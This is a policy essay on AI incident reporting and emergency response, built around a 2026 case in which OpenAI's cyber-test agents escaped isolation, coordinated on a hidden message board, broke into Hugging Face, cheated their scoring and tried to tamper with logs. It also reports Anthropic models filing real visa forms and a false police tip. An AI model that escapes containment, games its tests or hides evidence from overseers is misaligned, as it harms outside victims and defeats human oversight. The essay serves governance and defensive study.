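In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some safeguards off so that the results would reflect their full ability. The tests ran in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. Agents escaped, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its servers' worker processes and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours they expanded a single foothold into administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

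Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying what the agents had done. They found that about 1,200 agents, each supposedly working alone, had shared an unsanctioned message board (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of them took part in the attack.

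The dates in the following table come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August. The right-hand column assumes that a public responder existed and that the companies told it what they knew.

| Date in 2026 | What the companies knew and did | What a public responder could have done |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert led OpenAI's staff to the message board. The on-call team advised that the test could continue. | Ask OpenAI to stop the test until it could explain the messages. |
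| 5–7 July | OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal software service. It took the service offline, made repairs and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. | Have an outside expert check the repairs before the tests resumed. |
| 8–13 July | Agents reached the internet and then broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI did not notice. | Very little, unless Hugging Face called for help. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in. | Ask every developer with sufficiently capable agents to search its logs. |
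| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. | Ask OpenAI whether the attacker could be one of its agents. |
| 19 July | A new alert showed OpenAI that agents were misbehaving on its own network. It saw no connection with Hugging Face. | Compare the evidence from the two companies. |
| 20 July | The companies found the same stolen credentials in both investigations. OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible and blocked the test. | Confirm the halt and start looking for other victims. |
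| 21–25 July | OpenAI told the public, shut down the related models and stopped all training and use of the main one. | Check that every copy was off. OpenAI found another on 29 July. |

Between 16 and 20 July, Hugging Face and OpenAI each held part of the evidence and had no reason to compare it. A responder who knew about both investigations might have connected them a day or more earlier. That would have helped OpenAI, where agents were still gaining access to internal systems on 19 July, and the owners of four accounts on other services that agents had used. It would have been too late to spare Hugging Face, which had already stopped the intrusion, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first public statement.

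The larger opportunity came before the attack. Staff had seen the message board on 27 June, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp its significance when they dealt with the damage in July. By then the behaviour had been under way for at least six weeks. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several missed signs, and OpenAI concedes that some could have triggered an earlier response. The signs are easier to recognise in hindsight. As far as OpenAI knew on 5 July, no outsider had been harmed, and a public official might also have let the tests resume. Whether OpenAI had a legal duty to report anything by that date is a separate question.

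OpenAI's later pauses went beyond the model behind the attack. Its September post *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in August in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models meant for deployment. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. The Press Trust of India reported that in September OpenAI paused other training and testing of its most capable models after an agent got around internet restrictions. On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and suspended its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Both companies paused voluntarily, and each could decide for itself when it was safe to resume.

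### Whether responders can tell the categories apart

On 16 July Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it, but not who was running the agent. If a criminal had sent it, the attack was misuse and a job for the police. It took four more days to learn that nobody had ordered the attack.

It was harder to tell whether the incident was accidental or adversarial, and the evidence is still mixed. OpenAI first said that the models were fixated on finding the answers to a test. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's post-mortem, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Both accounts suggest an accident, and so does the message board, because Gruetzemacher lists unplanned coordination among the accidental causes. But Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents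 found a universal way to cheat within four hours, then worked for days to make the scoring system accept it and tried to tamper with logs. Agents that evade controls and interfere with evidence are a problem for responders even if they are only trying to get a better score.

The investigators published these findings on 26 August, more than five weeks after OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers. METR expects a full inquiry into such an incident to take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Responders therefore won't know the motive when they have to act.

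Even the difficulty of regaining control was unclear at the time. Agents had been reaching the internet for 12 days without OpenAI's knowledge, but OpenAI blocked the test within a day of the alert that led it to them. Once OpenAI was looking, regaining control was nowhere near "extremely costly", so the attack probably falls outside Gruetzemacher's definition of loss of control.

The first step, cutting off the system's access and preserving the evidence, is much the same for every category. The category matters more when deciding whether to restart the system. A quick restart is reasonable after an accident, but when OpenAI resumed its tests two days after the July alert, agents found another way out the next day. Responders who can't tell an accident from an adversary should therefore stop the system and restart it only after the checks they would demand for an adversary. Stopping an internal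 test loses some research time. But a long halt to a model that hospitals use every day could do more harm than the original fault, so responders would need stronger evidence to justify one.

Because of this uncertainty, the institution should take reports of any severe event that may involve an AI system, then hand over those that another agency is better placed to lead. An institution that accepted only confirmed cases of loss of control would have turned Hugging Face away on 16 July. The speeds in the table are estimates, and the hardest cases will fit more than one row.

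| Scenario | Response speed | Expertise required | The institution's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical attack planned with a chatbot | Hours, before the attack | Police intelligence, review of account records | Pass warnings to the police |
| Cyber misuse | Hours | Network defence, analysis of AI agents' logs | Support the cyber agency |
| Biological misuse | Hours from the first suspicion, though that may come weeks after release | Epidemiology, laboratory science, reconstruction of what the model told the user | Support health authorities |
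| Flaw in widely shared software | Weeks of private preparation, then hours | Software security, knowledge of which services depend on what | Connect developers with the cyber agency |
| Fast accidental loss of control | Seconds for an automatic halt, hours for diagnosis | Engineering of the affected sector, behaviour of interacting agents | Lead, with the sector's regulator |
| Adversarial loss of control | Minutes to hours for containment, weeks for verification | AI behaviour, digital forensics, data-centre and network operations | Lead |
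| Control impossible to regain | Years of work beforehand | Security engineering, infrastructure design | Identify weaknesses for infrastructure owners and regulators to fix |

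## Making sure the institution is told in time

A response institution has to hear about an event while it can still act, but the people who know first often have reasons to keep quiet. Governments learned this from nuclear power forty years ago, and the rules they wrote in response are a natural place to start.

### What Chernobyl changed

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986. Western countries found out on the morning of 28 April, when a monitor at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected radioactive material on a worker's shoes. The Soviet Union announced the accident that evening, nearly three days after the explosion. The delay mattered because simple precautions, such as keeping children indoors and away from fresh milk, do the most good in the first days.

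In September 1986 the member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two treaties. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident applies when radioactive material has escaped, or is likely to, and may cross a border in amounts that matter for another country's safety. The country responsible must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and every state that may be physically affected, giving the nature, time and place of the accident. It must then send other information that would help them limit the harm, such as the assumed cause, the weather and radiation readings. Each country names a contact point available at all hours. The second treaty, on assistance, lets a country in an emergency ask others for experts and equipment, and requires the countries it asks to reply promptly. Neither treaty sets a deadline in hours or a penalty for failing to notify or reply.

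The IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre, founded in 2005, receives these notices day and night. Countries also rate events on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, a voluntary scale for explaining events to the public. It has seven levels, each about ten times as severe as the one below.

The meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima plant in March 2011 tested these arrangements. Nobody could hide the accident, and the IAEA's centre was in touch with Japanese officials within hours of the earthquake, but the quality of the information was a problem. Japan rated the accident at level 4 on 12 March, level 5 on 18 March and level 7, the maximum, only on 12 April, although most of the radiation had escaped in the first weeks. Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, publicly asked for more and faster information and flew to Tokyo to get it. The agency could pass on what Japan told it but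 had no clear mandate to publish its own forecasts. Its members gave it that mandate in September 2011.

Several of these arrangements suit AI well. The duty to notify begins when harm is *likely*, the first message needs only a few facts, and somebody is always there to receive it. A severity rating can take a month to settle, as it did after Fukushima, so a first report shouldn't have to include one.

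The treaties rely on two conditions that AI lacks. A government usually knows where its reactors are and when one is in trouble, but a private developer knows first about an AI agent. Radiation also sets off instruments in other countries, whereas an AI agent that breaks into computers leaves traces mainly in their logs, which may not show who was running it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and finds critics making similar points about private developers and the difficulty of detecting AI. Hatz replies that a difference can itself be a lesson. Here the lesson is that companies must be required both to look for AI incidents and to report them.

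### The reporting duties now in law

The European Union, California and New York have each imposed a reporting duty on frontier developers. The EU's AI Act states the duty in general terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice adds deadlines.

| Law | Event covered | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
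| EU Code of Practice | The same, and also serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The same | None of its own |
| California's SB 53 | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | $1 million per violation |
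| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Largely the same as California's | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. The EU's reporting duty has applied since August 2025, but the EU could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, a few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

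California officials said this attack did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the research organisation GovAI. The wording of SB 53 helps explain why. The first kind of incident it lists is theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but only if someone dies or is injured. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The third is a loss of control that causes death or injury. The agents that broke into Hugging Face hurt nobody, and no published estimate of the damage comes near $1 billion.

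The fourth kind is the only one that requires no harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The agents did try to tamper with logs. SB 53 exempts deception during a test designed to provoke it, but OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so the exemption might not apply. Someone would still have to show the increase in catastrophic risk, and the developer, which has little reason to read the definition broadly, would judge that first.

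GovAI reports that OpenAI did notify the EU. The most likely reason is that the Code, which OpenAI has signed, explicitly names cyberattacks and doesn't require anyone to be hurt. The Code's reporting deadline also starts running once a company suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model was involved, so the company can't postpone its report until an investigation is complete. This is close to the nuclear rule.

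### Where the time goes

OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal on 18 June, US time, and the company told the Australian government 84 days later. OpenAI took 55 days to discover the breach and another 29 to report it. If a deadline had run from 12 August, when the security team had documented the intrusion, a 24-hour rule would have required a report by 13 August, New York's 72-hour rule by 15 August and California's 15-day rule by 27 August. Even under California's rule, the government would have been told two weeks sooner. But a deadline that runs from discovery would not have shortened the 55 days before OpenAI knew about the breach.

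*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a similar case. Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete applications, one in May and 19 in August, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

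Anthropic detected the applications only in late September, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, and reported them itself. In the same period it found that one of its models had sent the Philadelphia police a tip on 18 July about a homicide that never happened. Nobody at the company had noticed for 72 days. It told the police in early October, and they complained about the delay. In both cases the company reported fairly soon after it found out, so better monitoring could have brought the reports forward by months, and a stricter deadline by days at most.

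An institution therefore needs rules for both periods. For the period before discovery, GovAI recommends that governments specify what data developers must preserve and require more reliable ways to tell whose agent did what. Better attribution would have helped Hugging Face, because a victim that can identify an agent's operator can report the intrusion without waiting for the developer to search its own logs. A law could also start the reporting deadline when a company *should* have known about an incident, based on the monitoring that competent developers do. Lawyers would argue about that standard for years, but companies would no longer gain extra time by failing to monitor.

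Delays also occur after a report arrives, as Services Australia's unread inbox showed. But a small duty team should be able to read serious reports on the day they arrive. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar article by the co-founder of the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that four frontier developers disclosed between July and October, and puts the true number at more than 80. Mitiga sells incident response, so its co-founder has some interest in a high count, but even 80 cases in four months would average 20 a month.

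### The American process since October 2026

Anthropic's visa applications prompted the White House to act. The Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump had just created, declared that developers must disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes it as adding, "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated." UA.News notes that reports of the demand mentioned no way to check compliance and no penalty. The demand has no law behind it, so it is effectively a request, though companies that want the government's goodwill may well comply.

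At its first formal meeting, in mid-October, the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents. Its chairman, Jay Clayton, said on 17 October that the group was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk. The task force has 120 days to send the president its recommendations, so they should arrive in early 2027.

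On 16 October the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued ten voluntary practices for incidents that happen while developers train or test AI agents. The most useful part is the definition of a *control incident*. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that in such an incident, an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task, or the operator's means of oversight. Hoefer points out that it counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. The visa applications therefore fit the definition, although they injured nobody. A *control near miss* stops short of a control incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

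The agencies ask companies to meet their legal reporting duties first, then share AI-specific details with NIST and the NSA. They also ask companies to tell everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including systems it only passed through. When describing the incident, the company should explain the agent's unsanctioned actions as well as the damage.

This definition leaves a gap that matters for a backstop, because "uninstructed" excludes anything an agent does because an attacker told it to, such as through hidden commands on a web page. The distinction is sensible for engineers, who need to know whether the fault lies in the agent or in its defences against strangers. But a company often won't know in the first hours whether an attacker was involved, and it will lose critical time if it waits to find out before deciding where to send its report. A single address for both kinds of event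 would avoid this delay, and the agencies could sort the reports afterwards.

In November the White House moved away from using the threat of liability to enforce AI safety, an approach it had favoured a month earlier (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). At a meeting on the 12th, task-force officials advised agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for the next 12 months or longer, according to an unnamed official cited in 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026). The official said that the old standards for regulatory action might be outdated and discourage companies from sharing important information.

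The published accounts differ on who would benefit. 金融界 describes an incentive for AI companies. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describes relief for companies whose defences an AI-driven attack has overwhelmed. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, which carries an official statement, also refers to operators of critical infrastructure who fear legal consequences if they come forward. These proposals would have quite different effects. Punishing a power company for reporting a break-in makes little sense unless its security was negligent, because it was the victim. But a developer whose agent broke in caused the harm, so a broad release from liability would weaken its incentive to prevent another break-in.

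### Mandatory or voluntary reports

The voluntary system has produced a good deal of information. For example, Anthropic reported its visa applications although no law clearly required it to. But a backstop can't rely on voluntary disclosure because, according to CNA, developers often disclosed agents' breakouts weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them.

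Cybersecurity has precedents for mandatory reporting, but they have been slow to take effect. A 2022 US law will require operators of critical infrastructure to report significant cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, but CISA is still finishing the detailed rules, as Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* explains. A government that wants mandatory AI reports should expect similar arguments about who is covered, and should keep a voluntary channel open until its rules take effect.

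Most proposals keep both channels permanently. In 2024 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed requiring developers to report defined incidents, letting them report others voluntarily, and giving the public a simple way to report too. Public reports matter because outsiders may notice an attack first, as Hugging Face did when it was attacked. Staff will also receive many complaints about minor problems such as rude chatbots, but filtering these out is a smaller problem than missing a real intrusion.

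A reporting duty also differs from the routine exchange of safety knowledge. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, describes information sharing as continuous and running in several directions, whereas a report is a formal notice to a designated authority. Companies can share general lessons slowly and on their own terms, but a backstop depends on the formal notice because it has to know who should have reported and when.

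### Near misses or confirmed harm

If companies only have to report confirmed harm, officials lose most of the warning time. According to OpenAI's timeline, the company found on 5 July that agents had taken over an internal software service, and the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. If a law had covered control incidents inside a company, a 24-hour rule would have required a report by 6 July and a 72-hour rule by 8 July. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. An official who received a report on 6 July would at least have known whom to call when Hugging Face announced the break-in.

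GovAI recommends extending mandatory reports to near misses and to events during training, testing and internal use. But *near miss* is hard to define in a statute because almost any error could have led to something worse. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts all such events as incidents. That makes sense for research, but a company's duty officer would be unsure which events to report.

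In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, a paper from the evaluation company Apollo Research, Ortega (2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. This is a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable threat, made up of specific claims and the evidence for each. Any event that weakens one of these claims would then count as an incident.

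Suppose a developer claims that its model can't help a technically skilled person with no security training to find and exploit software flaws. If such a person does so once with the model's help, the developer has to report it even if nobody was harmed, because it weakens the claim. The definition covers near misses without listing them, and it can cover kinds of failure that legislators didn't foresee. It also lets officials check the report against the developer's claim.

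In Ortega's second phase, the developer notifies a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering the incident. The agency coordinates emergency containment if necessary. In the third phase, the agency investigates with extensive access to the model and can require all relevant developers to fix the weakness it finds. Ortega defends each step by comparing it to American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, where an accident could also kill thousands of people quickly.

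The proposal has two weaknesses. The first is that developers write their own claims, and fewer events will weaken a vague claim than a precise one. An agency would therefore have to reject vague cases before release, which takes skilled staff who are already scarce. The second is that the proposal covers models in public use, whereas OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, its Medicare breach and Anthropic's visa applications all came from internal testing. Ortega accepts that developers could also write such cases for internal use, and the events of 2026 suggest that they should. A case for a testing programme might claim that agents can't reach the open internet, and the developer would then have to report the first alert suggesting that they can.

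### How fast, and with how much detail

Short reporting deadlines have drawbacks. The people who write the report are also the ones trying to stop the agent, and early facts are often wrong. A company that must defend every statement in its report will involve its lawyers, which takes time.

The law can avoid much of this by asking for several reports instead of one. The nuclear convention does this, as does the EU's Code, which requires an initial report, updates at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. An AI backstop could ask for a call within 24 hours that covers the system involved, what it did, whether it is still running, who else may be affected, and who can answer questions. A fuller account could follow within 15 days. The law should let companies correct the first report without penalty, since otherwise they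 have good reason to delay it. Less serious near misses could go into a monthly summary, so that they don't distract from urgent calls.

A company can report an incident only if it knows about it. An AI agent may run on rented servers, with tools from one supplier and a model from another. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 asked for stronger contract terms on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities. These terms would determine whether a cloud provider that notices unusual activity has to alert the company immediately, even at night.

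### Protection for those who report

Hoefer observes that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew, all of which would help a plaintiff or a prosecutor. Because of this risk, the National Law Review's article recommends conducting investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, so that the findings can stay privileged (protected from disclosure in court). This is reasonable legal advice to a client, but it could deprive a backstop institution of the facts it most needs.

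Aviation has a well-tested compromise. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them. A pilot who reports within ten days generally escapes a penalty for an unintentional violation, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* also considers whether a regulator or an agency without regulatory powers should run such a system. A backstop that can order a halt will be more threatening to report to than NASA, but it could still promise not to pass voluntary reports of near misses to the officials who impose fines.

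Any protection for AI companies should be narrow and depend on how quickly they report. A company that reports on time could be free from regulatory fines based on the report itself, while its victims keep the right to sue and prosecutors can still use evidence from other sources. OpenAI would have qualified by calling Australia on 13 August, but not by waiting until 10 September. GovAI recommends piloting such safe harbours first, which seems wise given how little anyone knows about their effect on AI companies. In *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, the privacy group EPIC objects to broader relief in a Senate proposal that would limit both the liability of large technology firms and the states' power to enforce the law against them.

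Employees need separate protection because their interests may differ from the company's. SB 53 protects certain safety staff from retaliation if they warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger. An engineer who sees an alert dismissed, as OpenAI's staff did with the message board in June, may be a public body's only early source. If the law applies only once the danger looks catastrophic, it gives that engineer little protection.

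### Who investigates

OpenAI let outside researchers study the Hugging Face attack, but the investigation was voluntary and limited in scope, and GovAI says it left important questions unanswered. EU rules don't require independent investigations or make developers routinely share the lessons with each other. GovAI wants governments to require both after sufficiently serious events, and to check that the company has made the fixes. CSET goes further and proposes a permanent independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents.

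Independent investigation of one incident also affects how soon the institution hears of the next. According to TechRadar's article, Anthropic blamed several of its incidents mainly on operational failures. Because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner, machines were connected to the live internet while the models were told they were in an offline simulation. Any developer that uses outside testers could make the same mistake, and could check for it in an afternoon once it knew to. If an investigator promptly told other developers about the mistake, several hidden incidents might come to light at once.

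Investigators need the evidence to still exist when they arrive. The October guidance lists what developers should keep, including the model's weights, the test environment, tamper-resistant logs and the actions that safeguards blocked. It also recommends having people verify the key facts and cross-checking them with models from a different family, since an agent's own account of its conduct is poor evidence. All this is voluntary in the United States, and storing so much data is expensive. A law could limit the cost by requiring developers to keep the data for a short period that is automatically extended if a reportable event occurs. The first call to the institution would then also preserve the evidence, even if the company and the institution still disagreed about how serious the event was.

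## Deciding when an incident becomes an emergency

An AI duty team that receives 20 serious reports a month can settle nearly all of them with advice and a few phone calls. Occasionally a report will require exceptional measures, and someone has to formally decide that an emergency exists. This decision, called a *declaration*, unlocks special powers or duties. A late declaration gives the harm time to spread, while a mistaken one may cut people off from services they depend on. Health officials have made such decisions under a written international procedure since 2007, and their record includes slow declarations and a very fast one.

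### How the world declares a health emergency

The International Health Regulations bind nearly every country. Governments rewrote them in 2005, after the 2003 outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) showed that rules written for a few familiar diseases did not cover a new one. Under the Regulations, each country decides whether it must notify the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, of an event, and WHO's Director-General then decides whether the event is a "public health emergency of international concern".

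A single case of any of four diseases obliges a country to notify WHO: smallpox, polio from a wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. For other events, officials use a questionnaire called the decision instrument. The current version, in the World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024), asks four questions:

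- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

A country that answers yes to any two of the questions must notify WHO within 24 hours of its assessment. The guidance sets a low bar, since an event can count as serious before anyone has fallen ill, and enquiries from the foreign press are enough for a yes to the fourth question. The list of four diseases prevents arguments where delay would be most dangerous, and the questions cover diseases that nobody thought to list. A false alarm does little harm at this stage, because a notification mainly starts a conversation with WHO.

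Declaring an emergency has stricter criteria. The event must be extraordinary, endanger other countries through the spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated international response. The Director-General first consults the country concerned. If the two agree that there is an emergency, the Director-General asks a committee of outside experts what to recommend. If they can't agree within 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether the event qualifies. The affected country can present its case to the committee but can't postpone the meeting. The Director-General makes the final decision in either case.

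A declaration allows WHO to issue temporary recommendations, which no country has to follow, and to share more of what the affected country has told it. An AI declaration that allowed officials to halt a system would have greater consequences, so a mistake would do more harm.

### Two slow declarations and a fast one

Ebola began spreading in Guinea in December 2013, and WHO publicly reported the outbreak on 23 March 2014. The Director-General declared an emergency on 8 August, 138 days later. By then countries had reported about 1,700 cases and more than 900 deaths. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people. A panel that WHO commissioned afterwards called the delay unjustifiable. The committee was not to blame, because it didn't meet until August and only the Director-General could convene it. The person who decided whether to declare an emergency therefore also controlled when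 the committee would formally consider it.

WHO took 30 days to declare COVID-19 an emergency after learning of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, China, on 31 December 2019. The committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and split, and the Director-General did not declare an emergency. When it met again on 30 January, the committee supported a declaration, and the Director-General declared an emergency that day. Between the two meetings, WHO's count of confirmed cases rose from about 580 to about 7,800, although some of the increase came from wider testing.

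The week's delay in declaring an emergency mattered, but many governments also did little in February, after the declaration. Some acted only when the Director-General called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, a term with no legal force. Declaring an AI emergency a week sooner would likewise achieve little if nobody had agreed beforehand what each organisation must do next.

In May 2026 WHO moved much faster. On the 17th the Director-General declared an emergency over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda before convening the committee, which no Director-General had done before, according to WHO (2026). WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reported eight laboratory-confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in Congo's Ituri province, and two confirmed cases in Uganda's capital. This was thin evidence by the standards of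 2014, but eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested that the outbreak was much larger than the official count. The committee met two days later and agreed with the decision.

WHO's original announcement wrongly included a confirmed case in Kinshasa, Congo's capital; a second test came back negative. WHO corrected the announcement the same day, and the declaration stood because it didn't depend on any single case. An AI institution that declares an emergency early will also get some facts wrong, so it should avoid basing a declaration on one log file or one company's account.

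The two governments had been frank about the outbreak, and neither delayed the declaration. If either had objected, the matter would have gone to the committee after up to 48 hours of talks. A developer whose agent has escaped may be less cooperative than a health ministry, so an AI law should let the developer respond quickly without letting it delay the decision. A fast declaration also cannot make up for time lost before detection. The virus had already been circulating for some time, and WHO (2026) was still updating its recommendations in late November.

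### What changed in 2025

Amendments to the Regulations took effect in most WHO member states on 19 September 2025. The United States had set the process in motion, as Burci (2026), in *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)*, recounts, but it later rejected the result. The main addition is a higher category, the *pandemic emergency*. To qualify, a communicable disease must meet four conditions:

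- It has spread widely within several countries.
- It is exceeding the capacity of their health systems.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption.
- It requires rapid and enhanced international action, involving the whole of government and society.

A high risk is enough to meet each of the first three criteria, so the Director-General can act before hospitals fill up. The Ebola epidemic of 2026 did not qualify.

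The amendments also changed the *Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events*. The original covered events of unknown cause in general, while the new version specifically mentions clusters of severe respiratory disease of unknown or novel cause, which is how COVID-19 first appeared. Other amendments deal with funding and fair access to vaccines and treatments.

The South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries, stresses that none of these changes gives WHO new powers. They also do little to speed up declarations. India, New Zealand and the United States proposed that countries assess events within 48 hours of receiving the relevant information (WHO, 2023). The final article on notification has no such limit, although a separate annex requires countries to be *able* to assess urgent reports that quickly. Governments also added a level above the existing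 declaration but none below it, and an AI institution needs a lower level more than a higher one.

### Eight gates for AI incidents

AI has no equivalent procedure in force, but Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, designed one and tried it on ten incidents. It sorts incidents into three groups. *Escalate* means that countries need to coordinate, *alert* means that they should share information or offer support, and *discard* means that no international response is needed. An incident passes through eight gates in order:

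1. **AI causation.** Was AI a causal factor, and how confident are the assessors?
2. **Scope.** Does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military systems?
3. **Immediate escalation.** Did a model assist with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leave the developer's custody, or did the developer lose control of it? Any of these leads to escalation, even if no harm has occurred.
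4. **Pattern.** Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, the assessors judge them together.
5. **Harm.** Does the harm belong to a recognised category, and does it reach level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)?
6. **Spread.** Does containment require international coordination?
7. **Irreversibility.** Could permanent damage in one country affect others? Assessors check whether anyone can contain the event, regain control, repair the technology and undo the effects on society.
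8. **Near miss.** Did a narrowly averted incident reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

Severe harm that crosses borders triggers escalation. Near misses and less severe cross-border events trigger an alert. The paper's summary of these rules doesn't specify the response to irreversibility alone.

Gate 3 resembles the list of four diseases. Gate 4 comes from DORA, the EU's rules on digital resilience in finance, which make firms combine incidents with the same root cause. Gomez and colleagues considered 27 possible criteria and rejected intent, partly because assessors can rarely establish it early. The health rules likewise apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. Leaving out intent suits AI well, because investigators were still debating the Hugging Face agents' motives weeks after the attack.

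A national institution would need to change gate 6, because an emergency can be confined to one country. The new test could be whether containment requires more than the ordinary powers of the agency in charge.

### The test on ten incidents

Five incidents led to escalation, two to an alert and three to a discard.

| Incident | Result | What mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-linked hackers' use of Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | Immediate escalation |
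| Mass production of sexualised deepfakes with the chatbot Grok | Escalate | Severity, once assessors combined the cases |
| Psychological harm to chatbot users | Escalate | Severity, once assessors combined the cases |
| Russian military intelligence's AI-assisted influence campaigns | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |
| Pro-Kremlin websites' seeding of AI training data | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |
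| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss with little actual harm |
| Coding agent's public attack on a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert | Operator and model unidentified |
| Alleged plot to use the poison ricin in India | Discard | AI involvement unconfirmed |
| Israeli military's reported use of AI to identify targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
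| OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI not among the causes |

Gomez and colleagues conclude that the framework works reliably for sudden, severe incidents in which AI's role is clear. Diffuse harm is harder to assess. The deepfakes and the psychological harm both led to escalation at the severity gate, although neither reached level 4 in any category. Both scored 3 in several categories, but the scale has no rule for adding these scores up, so two of the five escalations depended on the assessors' judgment that the total harm was severe.

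The ricin case would worry a duty officer more. Discarding it makes sense in hindsight, but AI involvement is often unconfirmed in the first hours of an event. A backstop would need a fourth outcome, *pending*, for cases where it keeps the file open and assigns someone to find out whether AI was involved.

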